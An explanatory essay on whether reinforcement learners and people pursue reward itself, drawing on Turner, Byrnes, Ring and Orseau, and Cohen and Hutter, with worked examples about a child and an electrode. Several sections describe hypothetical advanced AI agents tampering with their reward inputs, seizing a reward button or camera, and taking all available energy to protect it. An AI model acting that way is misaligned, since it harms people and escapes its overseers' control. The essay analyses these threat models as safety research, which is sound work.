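We could try to infer what people's circuits reward from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and if every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal.

A less obvious ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a result about what engineers call reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help a learner along. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then, at each step, add to the ordinary reward

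γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

This doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials we choose, because after discounting, the potential added on arriving in a situation cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting situation is left, and that is the same for every policy.

Suppose a child can walk to the shop and then either lick a lollipop or leave without one. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the shop's potential is 5, and every other potential is 0.

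| Step | First circuit | Second circuit, after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walking from home to the shop | 0 | 4.5 |
| Licking a lollipop at the shop | 10 | 5 |
| Leaving the shop without one | 0 | −5 |

The first circuit responds only to the lollipop, while the second also responds to reaching the shop. Walking to the shop and licking the lollipop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the first circuit and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 on the second. Walking there and leaving is worth 0 on both. A child who planned perfectly would therefore behave the same way with either circuit, so her behaviour would not reveal what her circuit detects.

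Real children don't behave perfectly, so the two circuits might lead them to learn differently along the way. Engineers use shaping because an early reward can speed up learning. But imperfect learning creates another ambiguity. Imagine twins whose circuits differ only in how they would respond to an electrode, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 0. If neither twin ever presses the button, and the same chance events happen to both, they will learn the same things and make the same choices all their lives. So if a model-free learner shows no interest in an electrode, we can't conclude that the electrode would bring it little reward or that its circuit has an objective other than activation.

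### Turner's argument that reward isn't a goal

Turner's July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". If the task were to get pizza, such an agent would give up the pizza to get the reward. The agent needn't have an explicit idea of reward.

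Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) probably won't become reward optimisers, or at least won't care mainly about reward. In his example, a person gets pizza with friends. The taste releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If she had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too and make her a little more like a reward optimiser, but reward doesn't create such thoughts automatically.

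Turner then imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise trash and pick it up. The robot may later find out what the button does, but this alone gives it no reason to want the button pressed. He asks why, if the robot works in a room with blue walls, we'd expect it to learn to pursue reward rather than blue walls.

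Turner disputes some readers' argument that because training selects agents for high reward, it should produce agents that want reward. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that want fitness. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as redness did in the maze with the red doors.

He also argues that proofs of convergence don't apply to real agents "even in spirit". If they did, a learning algorithm could force you to cross the world for cocaine, because the drug's high value would spread back, step by step, to wherever you are now. No sensible agent explores by trying every action once, since that would soon kill it. He is probably right about real agents, but his illustration is poor.

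Value iteration, the method he describes, computes values from a complete map of the world, without trial and error. The 2023 proof is closer to the algorithms he has in mind, and its learner keeps exploring without being forced to. Limited time and the risk of death are better reasons to doubt that a real agent would reach the optimum.

Turner's second claim is that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and shouldn't be read as a statement of how good an outcome is. Reward shaping fits this claim well, and he mentions it as the most prominent exception to the usual view that rewards express what the designer wants. In the shopping example, the 4.5 units for reaching the shop are there to help the child learn, and don't mean that being in a shop is good.

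A signal that changes a learner can also set a standard. A teacher's marks alter a pupil's habits and also show what the teacher counts as good work. In the softmax example, the standard is part of the mathematics, because the expected push is the slope of average reward and so points in the direction in which average reward rises fastest. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that the learner's training has the objective of more reward, even if the learner never gets near the maximum. Whether the claim has the same meaning for a brain depends on whether the brain's learning rules also follow the upward slope of some measure of total reward. Showing that reward changes connections between neurons is not enough to settle that question.

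In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the softmax rule. He had already written that his first claim might depend on the algorithm, but that the second should hold wherever reward is used to make local changes. The woman considering the surgeon's offer is planning, so the first claim may not apply to her.

### Whether the essay fits his earlier view

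The essay's first claim, that trained agents seldom pursue reward, fits easily with the signal reading Turner had defended to Collman earlier in 2022. If the claim is true, most people will fail to pursue whatever their circuits reward, as Turner had said.

The second claim is much harder to reconcile with the earlier exchange. If reward doesn't specify a goal, then the circuit has no goal of maximal activation, and there is nothing for a person to be misaligned with. Turner seems to have moved from the signal reading towards the no-objective reading. The two claims would be compatible if "objective" in the earlier exchange meant only the score by which a theorist ranks policies, but then "people are inner misaligned with their reward circuits" would mean little more than "people don't get the highest possible score", which would be true of almost any learner. Turner still uses the older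 vocabulary once in the essay, when he writes that an algorithm that did produce reward optimisers would "solve" (his scare quotes) inner alignment in its literal form.

A researcher behind the 2019 paper on learned optimization thought this second claim was mostly about terminology. He said their account had always assumed that training reinforces computations, and he was happy to call the criterion for reinforcement an "objective". Another commenter suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy optimises. This distinction clears up a lot of confusion about artificial agents, but it leaves open what the brain's training algorithm optimises.

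### Objections from people who expect more reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Turner had underrated how strongly training pushes agents to seek reward. If an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to do the task, so training should favour choosing that way. Incomplete exploration doesn't remove this pressure unless reward and task agree almost perfectly in practice, which is rare.

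Something similar can happen to the child. Calorie-free sweeteners activate her reward circuit without any sugar, so she'll get more reward if she goes for whatever tastes sweet than if she goes for sugar itself. Her experience therefore favours a goal one step closer to the reward signal. But experience can favour one step over another only if the two don't always occur together. Sweeteners give her sweetness without sugar, but in an ordinary childhood the signal from her taste buds and the activation of the circuit always occur together. Christiano's argument therefore gives us much less reason to expect people to want electrodes in their reward circuits than to expect them to like sweet things.

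He also doubted that humans are good evidence either way. Brains do many things besides learning from reward, and he didn't think a fear of death or a wish for one's children to succeed seemed to come from reward alone. Byrnes gives the reward circuits a larger role, but he too would have softened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily" do so.

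Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that the claim fails even when restricted to model-free training. Suppose we train a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. It learns to pull the left one. If we then stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one without reward, as Turner would predict. Now suppose we train a network with a memory in the same way, but swap the levers from time to time and feed it a record of its past rewards. After training stops, its connections no longer change, but when we swap the levers, it pulls the wrong one a few times and then switches to the other. Model-free training has produced a policy that keeps track of where the reward is.

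This is a good objection to any general rule that model-free training can't produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that such a network meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. Pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. It also matters that the network receives its rewards as an input. For the child, the question is whether the parts of her brain that choose have access to how strongly her reward circuit fired, or only to its effects on what they learn.

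Turner concedes that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that many probably do so weakly. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same thing as reward, that would be the choice he uses to define a reward optimiser, but he says he doesn't know how the two are related in the brain.

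### Target states and success metrics

In December 2025 a LessWrong writer distinguished between target states and success metrics. A target state is something an agent's actions aim to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity the agent uses to tell how valuable a state is, such as the reward signal that follows. On this view, Turner is right that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward as a target state, but wrong to treat it as merely something that pushes them into new habits, because reward is still being optimised as a success metric.

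The writer's first argument is that an animal that keeps learning must weigh what it already likes against the chance of finding something better, and that it needs a measure of reward to do so. This argument isn't strong, since Mei and colleagues showed in 2023 that the softmax rule can balance the two without representing the trade-off. The second argument is that animals seem to compare very different goods on a common scale, which is a claim about brains that experiments can test.

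The most interesting part of the proposal for the dispute between Turner and Collman is a footnote, where the writer suspects that a reward signal is evidence of value rather than value itself, much as signals from our eyes are evidence of distance. If so, stimulation by an electrode would be like an optical illusion, and a woman who refused it would be refusing to be fooled. This view is close to the detected-condition reading and has the same gap. We still need an account of what the signal is evidence of, and neither the learning rule nor the reward function provides one.

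## What a planning agent does once it understands its reward signal

Unlike a model-free learner, the woman who hears the surgeon's offer can plan. She can read about the operation, predict that it would activate her sugar circuit more strongly than any lollipop, and compare that future with one without the operation. Turner's essay therefore doesn't establish what she will choose.

A planning agent's choice depends on how it scores the futures it imagines. Suppose a lollipop would give a hungry person a reward of 10, and an electrode implanted in her reward circuit would give her 100. A planner that picks the plan it predicts will produce the largest reward signal would ask for the implant.

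A planner that can run its true reward function on an imagined future may choose differently. A chess program can do this because it has the rules and can check whether an imagined position is checkmate. Suppose the sugar circuit's rule is "send 10 when she is hungry and her taste buds signal sweetness". The rule gives 0 for an imagined afternoon with the electrode, since nothing sweet touches her tongue. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) recommends a principle of this kind, called current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change the function, so it has nothing to gain by tampering with it.

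People can't consult their reward circuits so freely. Someone who thinks she won't enjoy a film the second time has to watch it again to find out. People have to learn from experience what brings reward, and then plan with what they have learned.

### An agent whose desires keep changing

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes divides this third kind of planner into two parts. The first is an agent who imagines plans and carries out the one she finds most desirable. Her desires include everything that tips her towards one available option over another, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist a cigarette. The second, which Byrnes pictures as a little demon inside her head, is a process that edits her desires to match the reward signal. If she has 10 points of desire for something and it brings a reward of −5, the process makes her want it less.

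The process that updates a person's desires has no information about what the reward circuit responds to or what those desires are about, so it has to follow crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the person is thinking about when a surprise occurs. It can also work only with concepts the person already has, so a small child who doesn't know that she has a brain can't want a signal in it.

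Byrnes says the whole system is a reward-maximising agent, while the planning part is an agent driven by desires. A child who wants a plastic lollipop stops wanting it after she licks it, and next time she plans to get a real one. Over the years, corrections like this make her plans more rewarding. But she can plan a walk to the shop because she wants a lollipop, or to her friend's house because she wants to see her friend, without thinking about reward.

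This explains well how a person can learn from reward without pursuing it, but calling the whole system "reward-maximising" is generous. The updating process only closes the gap between desire and reward, so it would have nothing left to do if the woman lived a dull life of small rewards that she predicted perfectly. High reward comes from combining accurate desires with a planner that acts on the strongest of them. The updating process can correct a desire only after she has had the relevant experience, so it has never corrected her view of the electrode. Someone who holds the signal reading could still say that the system as a whole exists to maximise activation, but no part of it represents that aim, and we can't use the aim to predict her answer to the surgeon.

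Byrnes's model also gives a planner a reason to refuse the electrode. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner who knows that rewards edit desires can foresee that the electrode might change what she cares about in the same way, and she judges this prospect by her current desires. Ordinary foresight is enough to give her this reason, without Pope's assumption that pruning gives our values a tendency to preserve themselves.

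Byrnes also offers a variation that he thinks is closer to how brains work. When someone considers a plan, learned predictors estimate its effects on her body, such as whether she'll salivate, tense up or eat a lot. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these estimates with information about her current state, so a plan that leads to food becomes more desirable if she is hungry and less desirable if she has eaten too much. He uses this to explain how salt-deprived rats can want salt without first learning by trial and error that it has become rewarding.

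If this is right, people's innate circuitry can evaluate an imagined future after all, but only through learned predictions. The woman's predictors would presumably not predict food from the electrode, so her hunger would not make it more appealing. Her circuit would score the plan by the sugar she expects, not by how strongly the circuit itself would fire. That fits the detected-condition reading better than the signal reading, although it depends on a model of the brain that is still a hypothesis.

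In 2021 Byrnes described value as an expected sum of future rewards, but in 2025 he told a commenter that he didn't think anything in biology computes a discounted sum of this kind. On this view, someone thinks of going to the sweet shop, the thought seems good because it involves eating sweets, and she goes, without the total G playing any part in her planning.

### Which thoughts get the credit

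The updating process can make an educated adult want anything she has a concept of, including her own reward signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting a higher reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which is wanting a higher reward and caring about nothing else. If pleasure were the same thing as reward, he says, almost everyone would seem to have the weak drive but not the strong one, though he suspects the relationship between pleasure and reward is more complicated.

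A weak drive for reward can still outweigh other desires if the expected reward is large enough. Suppose the woman counts every 100 units of reward as 1 point of desire, and her friendships are worth 50 points to her. One press of the button is worth only 1 point, but the prospect of a hundred presses is worth 100. So to predict her choice, we'd need to know how weak her drive was and how much reward she expected.

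Byrnes gives three considerations that affect whether such a drive appears, one of which is timing. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the surprise, the reward signal is poorly timed to receive it, because it arrives with the surprise. The rustle of the wrapper and the sight of the lollipop come earlier, so they are better timed to receive credit.

Another consideration, which he calls "Finders Keepers", is that the first concept to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. We can work this out with a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Each concept in the child's mind has a strength V, and her prediction is the sum of these strengths. When a reward R arrives, every concept she has in mind changes by

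α × (R − sum of the strengths of all the concepts in mind)

where α (alpha) is the learning rate. The concepts share a single error, so if one of them already predicts the reward, there is nothing left for the others to gain.

Suppose a child has a learning rate of one half and gets a reward of 10 from each lollipop. After ten lollipops, the strength of "candy" is about 9.99. As a teenager, she learns in a biology lesson that candy causes a signal in her brain, and she thinks about the signal while she eats a lollipop. The prediction error is only about 0.01, so her concept of the signal gains about 0.005 in strength. She now knows that the signal predicts her reward as well as candy does, but she barely wants it.

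| What she has in mind | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Error | Gain for "signal in my brain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy and the signal, at her first lollipop ever | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Candy and the signal, after ten lollipops without thinking of the signal | 9.99 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| The button and the signal, at her first press of the electrode | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In Leon Kamin's experiments of the late 1960s, rats that had already learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light he later added to the noise. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

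Blocking protects her only while her rewards are predictable. The electrode brings a large reward that no earlier concept predicts, so one press could make both the button and the signal very desirable. Candy isn't a perfect predictor either, because the sugar circuit responds only when she's hungry. If she eats sweets equally often when hungry and when full, the strength of "candy" hovers around 5, which is too low when she's hungry and too high when she's full. Under the same rule, a concept that was in her mind only when the circuit fired would eventually gain all 10 units of strength, leaving candy with none.

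She can't see her circuit fire, but she may feel pleasure when it does, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule could assign some of the credit to that feeling. "Candy when I'm hungry" predicts the reward equally well, though, and she probably learned it long before she thought about her feelings. So the rule gives her some protection against wanting the signal, but how much depends on what she can notice and in what order.

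Byrnes last considers a possible bias towards simple sensory concepts. The taste of a lollipop is close to the raw input from the tongue, while "activity in my reward circuit" is an abstract idea from a biology lesson. He bases this on a contrast between the amygdala, whose predictions he thinks are limited to fairly simple functions of the senses, and parts of the prefrontal cortex that can use abstract knowledge. He admits he is still confused about how it works. Even if he's right, this bias would do little to prevent a desire for the feeling of pleasure, which isn't abstract.

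### The case that planners will seize the signal

Ring and Orseau argue in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that an ideal planner would choose to wirehead. Their agent, which no real computer could run, resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. It considers every computable world that fits its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

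They add a "delusion box", which lets the agent change what it observes before the observation reaches it. The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can set the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let p be the probability it assigns to there being such a box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if we generously assume a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

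p > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be about 67 per cent sure that there's a box. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure, because it has more to lose by being wrong.

Ring and Orseau have to assume that the agent plans ideally and has explored enough to become nearly certain that the box exists. In this part of the paper the agent also can't die, so it loses nothing by deceiving itself. When they let the world damage the agent's code, they argue that the best reward-seeker behaves like an agent that cares only about survival, because it has to stay intact to keep receiving its fake reward. They compare its use of the box to drug use, but note that it can still reason and take in information about the world.

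The most important assumption is that the agent's utility is the reward it observes. We can conclude that a planner whose goal is the reward signal will seize control of it, but not that training with reward produces such a planner. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original electrode experiments on rats, but only for agents that have reward signals.

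Ring and Orseau show that agents with goals other than reward can have the same problem. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will use the box to fake them, and an agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly will use it to make them easy to predict. Only the agent whose goal is to learn about the world avoids relying on the box, because it would learn nothing from fake observations. Similarly, a convincing film might satisfy a parent who wants to see her children happy, but not one who wants them to be happy.

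In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made an argument that doesn't assume the planner already wants the signal. Cohen and Hutter summarise it in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have all matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it has two theories of where reward comes from.

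The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the two. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will reject the theory that reward follows the box. From then on it will try to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently powerful agent would take all the energy it could get to protect the camera, leaving none for us.

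Cohen goes through six assumptions behind this argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. They were meant for advanced AI, but most also apply to a person considering an electrode.

| What the agent needs | Where it could fail | The woman and the electrode |
|---|---|---|
| To form theories about the source of reward at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle | She can do this |
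| To plan rationally and value information | Agents specially designed not to | She does so roughly |
| To find "reward follows the signal" about as plausible as "reward follows the world" | A chess program, for which winning is a much simpler theory | Likely if she knows some neuroscience |
| To be able to test the theories cheaply | Agents that care only about the next few rewards | Doubtful, since the test is brain surgery |
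| To have some way of taking control of the reward | Agents with very few possible actions | The surgeon offers one |
| To beat weaker opponents who try to stop it | Opponents who are just as capable | Nobody is trying to stop her |

Testing has a bigger downside for the woman than the table suggests. Cohen's agent still tries to maximise reward after its experiment and has only learned how to do it better, but in Byrnes's model, the woman's experiment could change what she wants. She therefore has a good reason not to run a test that might leave her caring less about her family, even if she would learn a lot from it.

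Learning where reward comes from also doesn't by itself make an agent pursue it. A neuroscientist can be convinced that her pleasure depends on activity in her brain and still want her children to be happy. The experiment changes what an agent pursues only if the agent is already trying to maximise whatever its best theory identifies as reward. Cohen's conclusion follows for agents that work this way, but we would still need to show that people do, which was the original question.

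In the interview, Cohen answers a version of this objection by saying that an agent that keeps finding itself in new video games has to treat some observations, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. By reward he means only these observations, and the agent can interfere with them. He also thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to. If someone says that a chess program just wants to win, he would say it believes that reward comes from winning. He considers these the same claim, but prefers his wording because it highlights the very strong bias the agent needs to rule out the other theory.

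His answer is persuasive for an agent that has to work out its task afresh in every new game, but less so for an adult with lasting attachments, who knows she loves her children without consulting her reward signal. And if reward is only evidence about a goal, an agent might decide that the paper had given it misleading evidence. Cohen considers a fix along these lines, in which people press a button to tell the agent that a reward doesn't count. But the agent could adopt a slightly longer theory, that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. To dismiss a reward as misleading, it would need some other standard to judge rewards by, such as the desires that Byrnes's planner already holds.

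### Whether a smarter agent looks closer to the reward

In 2025 a critic pressed Byrnes on this point in the comments on one of his posts. They were discussing an agent that gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. The critic thought that a very stupid agent would enjoy watching videos of the button, and a somewhat smarter one would care about the real button. A slightly smarter one still would realise that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and would want to get at the wire. The critic thought it "awfully delicate" to hope that the agent would stop at the right level, and suspected that evolution, not learning within a lifetime, had taught people to care about the real world.

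Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning will lose interest in the videos because no reward follows them. He compared the agent to a woman who has always liked jazz, becomes depressed, puts on a jazz record and finds that she doesn't enjoy it anymore. She turns it off and probably won't bother next time.

Byrnes answered differently about the wire. The agent might understand buttons and even have plenty of them, but understanding the wire doesn't make it want to cut into the wall. If it did short the wire, its values would change and it would want to do it again, so Byrnes agreed that wireheading is an attractor. But the agent has to decide whether to try it using its current values. If it thinks that pressing the real button is the best thing in the world, then shorting the wire would ruin that and brainwash it into not caring. Byrnes says the agent's preference for the real button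 isn't a factual mistake, so more intelligence wouldn't correct it.

Some people avoid addictive drugs. The critic took this as evidence that reinforcement learning can't fully explain human behaviour, while Byrnes took it as evidence that reinforcement learners don't necessarily want drugs.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about knowledge, since an agent can learn how a wire works without valuing what it does. But the agent still has to extend its values to plans it has never tried, and the critic could say that a smarter agent will extend them towards whatever its past rewards had most exactly in common. Byrnes himself says elsewhere that it is always hard to predict how a learned function will behave in unfamiliar situations. He gives a reason why a planner needn't want the wire, but he doesn't rule out the possibility that it will.

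A LessWrong commenter with a background in cognitive neuroscience went further than the critic, arguing that people do optimise for reward but do it badly. In the commenter's view, someone who refuses to enter a machine that would give her wonderful experiences may be thinking so vividly of the family she'd leave behind that she underrates everything else, and a better planner would add up the rewards more accurately and enter. Another commenter objected that many very capable people choose the things they love over their own pleasure. It is hard to call this an error without first establishing that they were trying to maximise their total reward.

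### How a few rewards can create the desire

Byrnes's planner may refuse the electrode before she has tried it, but he doesn't expect her to resist for long afterwards. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he is fairly confident that if a brain-like AI's reward function were connected to a physical button, the AI would come to want people to press it. He thinks this is a terrible plan for safety, because a powerful AI would want to take control of the button.

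The AI would have to receive a few rewards from the button. Telling it that the button exists wouldn't be enough, just as hearing about a drug doesn't make someone an addict. It should already understand the world reasonably well, and its other sources of reward should be weaker or switched off. It must be able to see somebody pressing the button, so that a noticeable event comes reliably and immediately before each reward and the updating process can easily attribute the reward to that event.

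The AI wouldn't need millions of repetitions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. Someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant may want to go back, and she can use what she already knows to book another table and work out which bus to take when the road is closed. The model-free child got hooked after about six presses, but they didn't teach her how to get to the clinic. After a single press, a planner could organise her whole life around pressing again.

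If the designers hide the button, Byrnes expects the AI to want to do the rewarded task for its own sake. Suppose they pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as it resumes. From the AI's point of view, the reward immediately follows sending the email, so sending a good email will feel satisfying in itself, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. Our own reward circuits are ordinarily hidden from us in the same way. The child sees the lollipop and not the circuit, so she comes to want lollipops. But when a patient stimulates her brain by pressing a switch she can see, we should expect her to want to press it.

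One commenter doubted that the result would be so simple, because people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them or to find a better drug. A very intelligent AI might similarly try to remove its desire for the button, or seek the mental state that the button causes. Byrnes answered that people want to stop because they have many other drives, which his plan would switch off first in the AI. He added that if the AI started to want other red buttons, it would press them, get no reward and lose interest. The first answer works for his AI but not for the woman, whose other desires remain and may keep competing with the electrode after she has tried it.

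In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes says that agents built on reinforcement learning and planning tend to "ruthlessly maximize" their reward function, though they may want something other than exactly what it rewards. If an AI gets a reward when its supervisor smiles, he expects it to want smiles, because smiles are easy to recognise, come just before the reward and correlate closely with it. This seems consistent with his 2021 argument, in which he used timing to explain why an agent might not want the signal itself. Together, his arguments suggest that an agent tends to want the last noticeable thing before the reward, which can be much closer to the signal than anyone intended without being the signal.

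He counts human brains among the systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning. He proposes that people aren't ruthless all the time because we have an unusual reward function that depends on what we are thinking as well as on what happens around us. He doesn't know how it works and has spent years trying to find out.

According to the 2026 essay, in most planners that learn about reward from experience, a part of the reward function that has never been active has no influence on what the agent wants now. An agent that understood itself well enough might even permanently delete that part before it ever became active. The woman's circuit has never responded to an electrode. If the surgeon offered instead to make it permanently unresponsive to electrodes, without affecting her enjoyment of food, she would have no reason to refuse under Byrnes's model, and her fear of addiction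 might lead her to accept.

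## What reward circuits evolved to do

Accounts of learning rules and planners take the reward signal as given, so they don't explain why sugar triggers the circuit in a hungry child and gravel doesn't. Explaining that requires the circuit's evolutionary history. Defenders of the detected-condition reading also hope this history will justify calling the signal an electrode produces a false alarm.

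### Selection acts on what animals do with the signal

A gene that alters the sugar circuit affects its own survival only through the animal's behaviour. It changes the reward signal, which changes what the animal learns and therefore what she does. Selection therefore favours signals that work well in real animals, with their short lives and poor planning, rather than signals that would work best in a perfect maximiser. Collman made this point briefly in 2022, but computer scientists had worked it out more than a decade earlier.

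Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned it into a well-defined problem. Take a learner A, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness F, such as its number of offspring. Give the learner a reward function r and let it live out its life, which produces a history h. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

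where the average runs over environments and over chance events within a life. The reward function affects the result only through the history it leads to. The total reward that the learner collects doesn't appear in the formula at all.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that a learner with an incomplete understanding of the world benefits from caring about intermediate things such as eating and sex. If it understood the world completely, they argued, the best choice would be a reward for fitness itself.

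The difference can be very large. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it without going there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in a life of 10,000 steps.

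The bird plans ahead with a flawed model of the world. The bird treats what it observes now as all there is to know, so it can't take into account that it has just searched a corridor and found nothing. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for taking actions the bird hadn't recently taken in the same place.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on unfamiliar actions | Average worms eaten |
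|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating nearly starves, because its model keeps predicting food where it once found food and the bird gets stuck. The best reward function puts almost seven times as much weight on unfamiliar actions as on eating, even though only eating adds to fitness. A bird with that reward function and a perfect planner would presumably still care much more about variety than about eating.

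In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether the advantage comes from the learner's limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching the worm could require planning up to eight steps ahead. Birds that planned at least that far did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. Many birds that couldn't plan that far did better with the extra reward for unfamiliar actions, which in some cases helped as much as planning two more steps ahead.

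Which reward function is best can also depend on how long an agent lives. In a simulation in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or learn the harder task of carrying a worm across the grid and using it to catch a fish, worth 1. The measure of success was the same for all lifespans. In lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function produced an agent that lived almost entirely on worms. In lives of 26,000 steps or more, it produced an agent that fished. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn, so only a long life left enough time for it to be worth learning.

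These results count against treating a strong reward signal as evidence that selection favoured getting as much of it as possible, but they don't refute the signal reading. Singh and colleagues describe the agent's goal as maximising the reward it accumulates over its life, and Sorg calls the agent's reward function its goals, as distinct from the designer's. Someone could accept the whole selection argument and still say that evolution, as designer, produced a creature whose training objective is reward. This was roughly Turner's answer to Collman. To answer this argument, Turner's opponents need to show that the reason a circuit evolved determines what its signal is about.

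### Evaluations that evolve

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by having a computer search through thousands of candidates. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman used simulated evolution instead. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, predators, walls and trees they could hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a movement. The evaluation network, which was inherited and stayed fixed for life, turned the same information into a single number for how good the situation was. Learning adjusted the action network during the creature's life, making a movement more likely if the number rose afterwards and less likely if it fell.

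Ackley and Littman simulated creatures without programming them to treat plants as good. The creatures died if they ran out of energy or health, and survivors passed on their neural networks with mutations. In their simulations, populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times because the original study gave no statistical tests. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning without inheritance and 837 for evolution without learning. Creatures that wandered at random lasted 864. Inheritance therefore added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. However, they stopped every run at 2,000 steps,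 which gave selection little time to improve anything.

In this design, creatures learn from changes in the evaluation, not from its level. If somebody fixed a creature's evaluation at its maximum, the creature would become more likely to repeat what it had just done, and would then learn nothing more. A circuit can therefore guide learning very well even if permanent maximal activation would be useless as a teaching signal.

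Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, thought Ackley and Littman had made it too easy for useful evaluations to evolve, because the evaluation network received readings of the creature's health and energy, the two quantities that determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their creatures less helpful information, in worlds with 16 situations and four actions. Useful evaluations still evolved in some of these worlds, but they were systematically wrong about fitness.

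In one world, a creature evolved to rate situation 14 at 0.905, although that situation was worth nothing to its fitness. It rated situation 12, which was worth +1, almost the same, at 0.922. Overrating situation 14 helped the creature avoid harm when it left situation 12. From situation 12, no action leads directly to anything good, and two of the four lead to harm. The creature at first tended to choose one of the harmful actions, but it learned to go to situation 14 instead because it overrated that situation.

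The high rating of situation 14 helped this evaluation network do well, so a reward signal isn't always mistaken when it fires at something that doesn't raise fitness. A better test for a mistake is whether firing in that kind of case helped the circuit to spread. Rating situation 14 highly passes this test, but firing in response to an electrode fails, because no ancestor had an electrode.

### How history could make an electrode a false alarm

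Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Most philosophers of biology would say that pumping is the heart's function and the noise isn't. A popular explanation is the selected-effects account, which says that a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why the trait still exists. On this account, pumping is the heart's function because hearts spread by pumping blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective.

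Ruth Millikan used functions of this kind to explain how a signal can be about something and can be wrong. In her theory, a signal's meaning depends on how whatever uses the signal responds to it. The signal means whatever had to be true for that response to help in the past cases that explain why the system persisted. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

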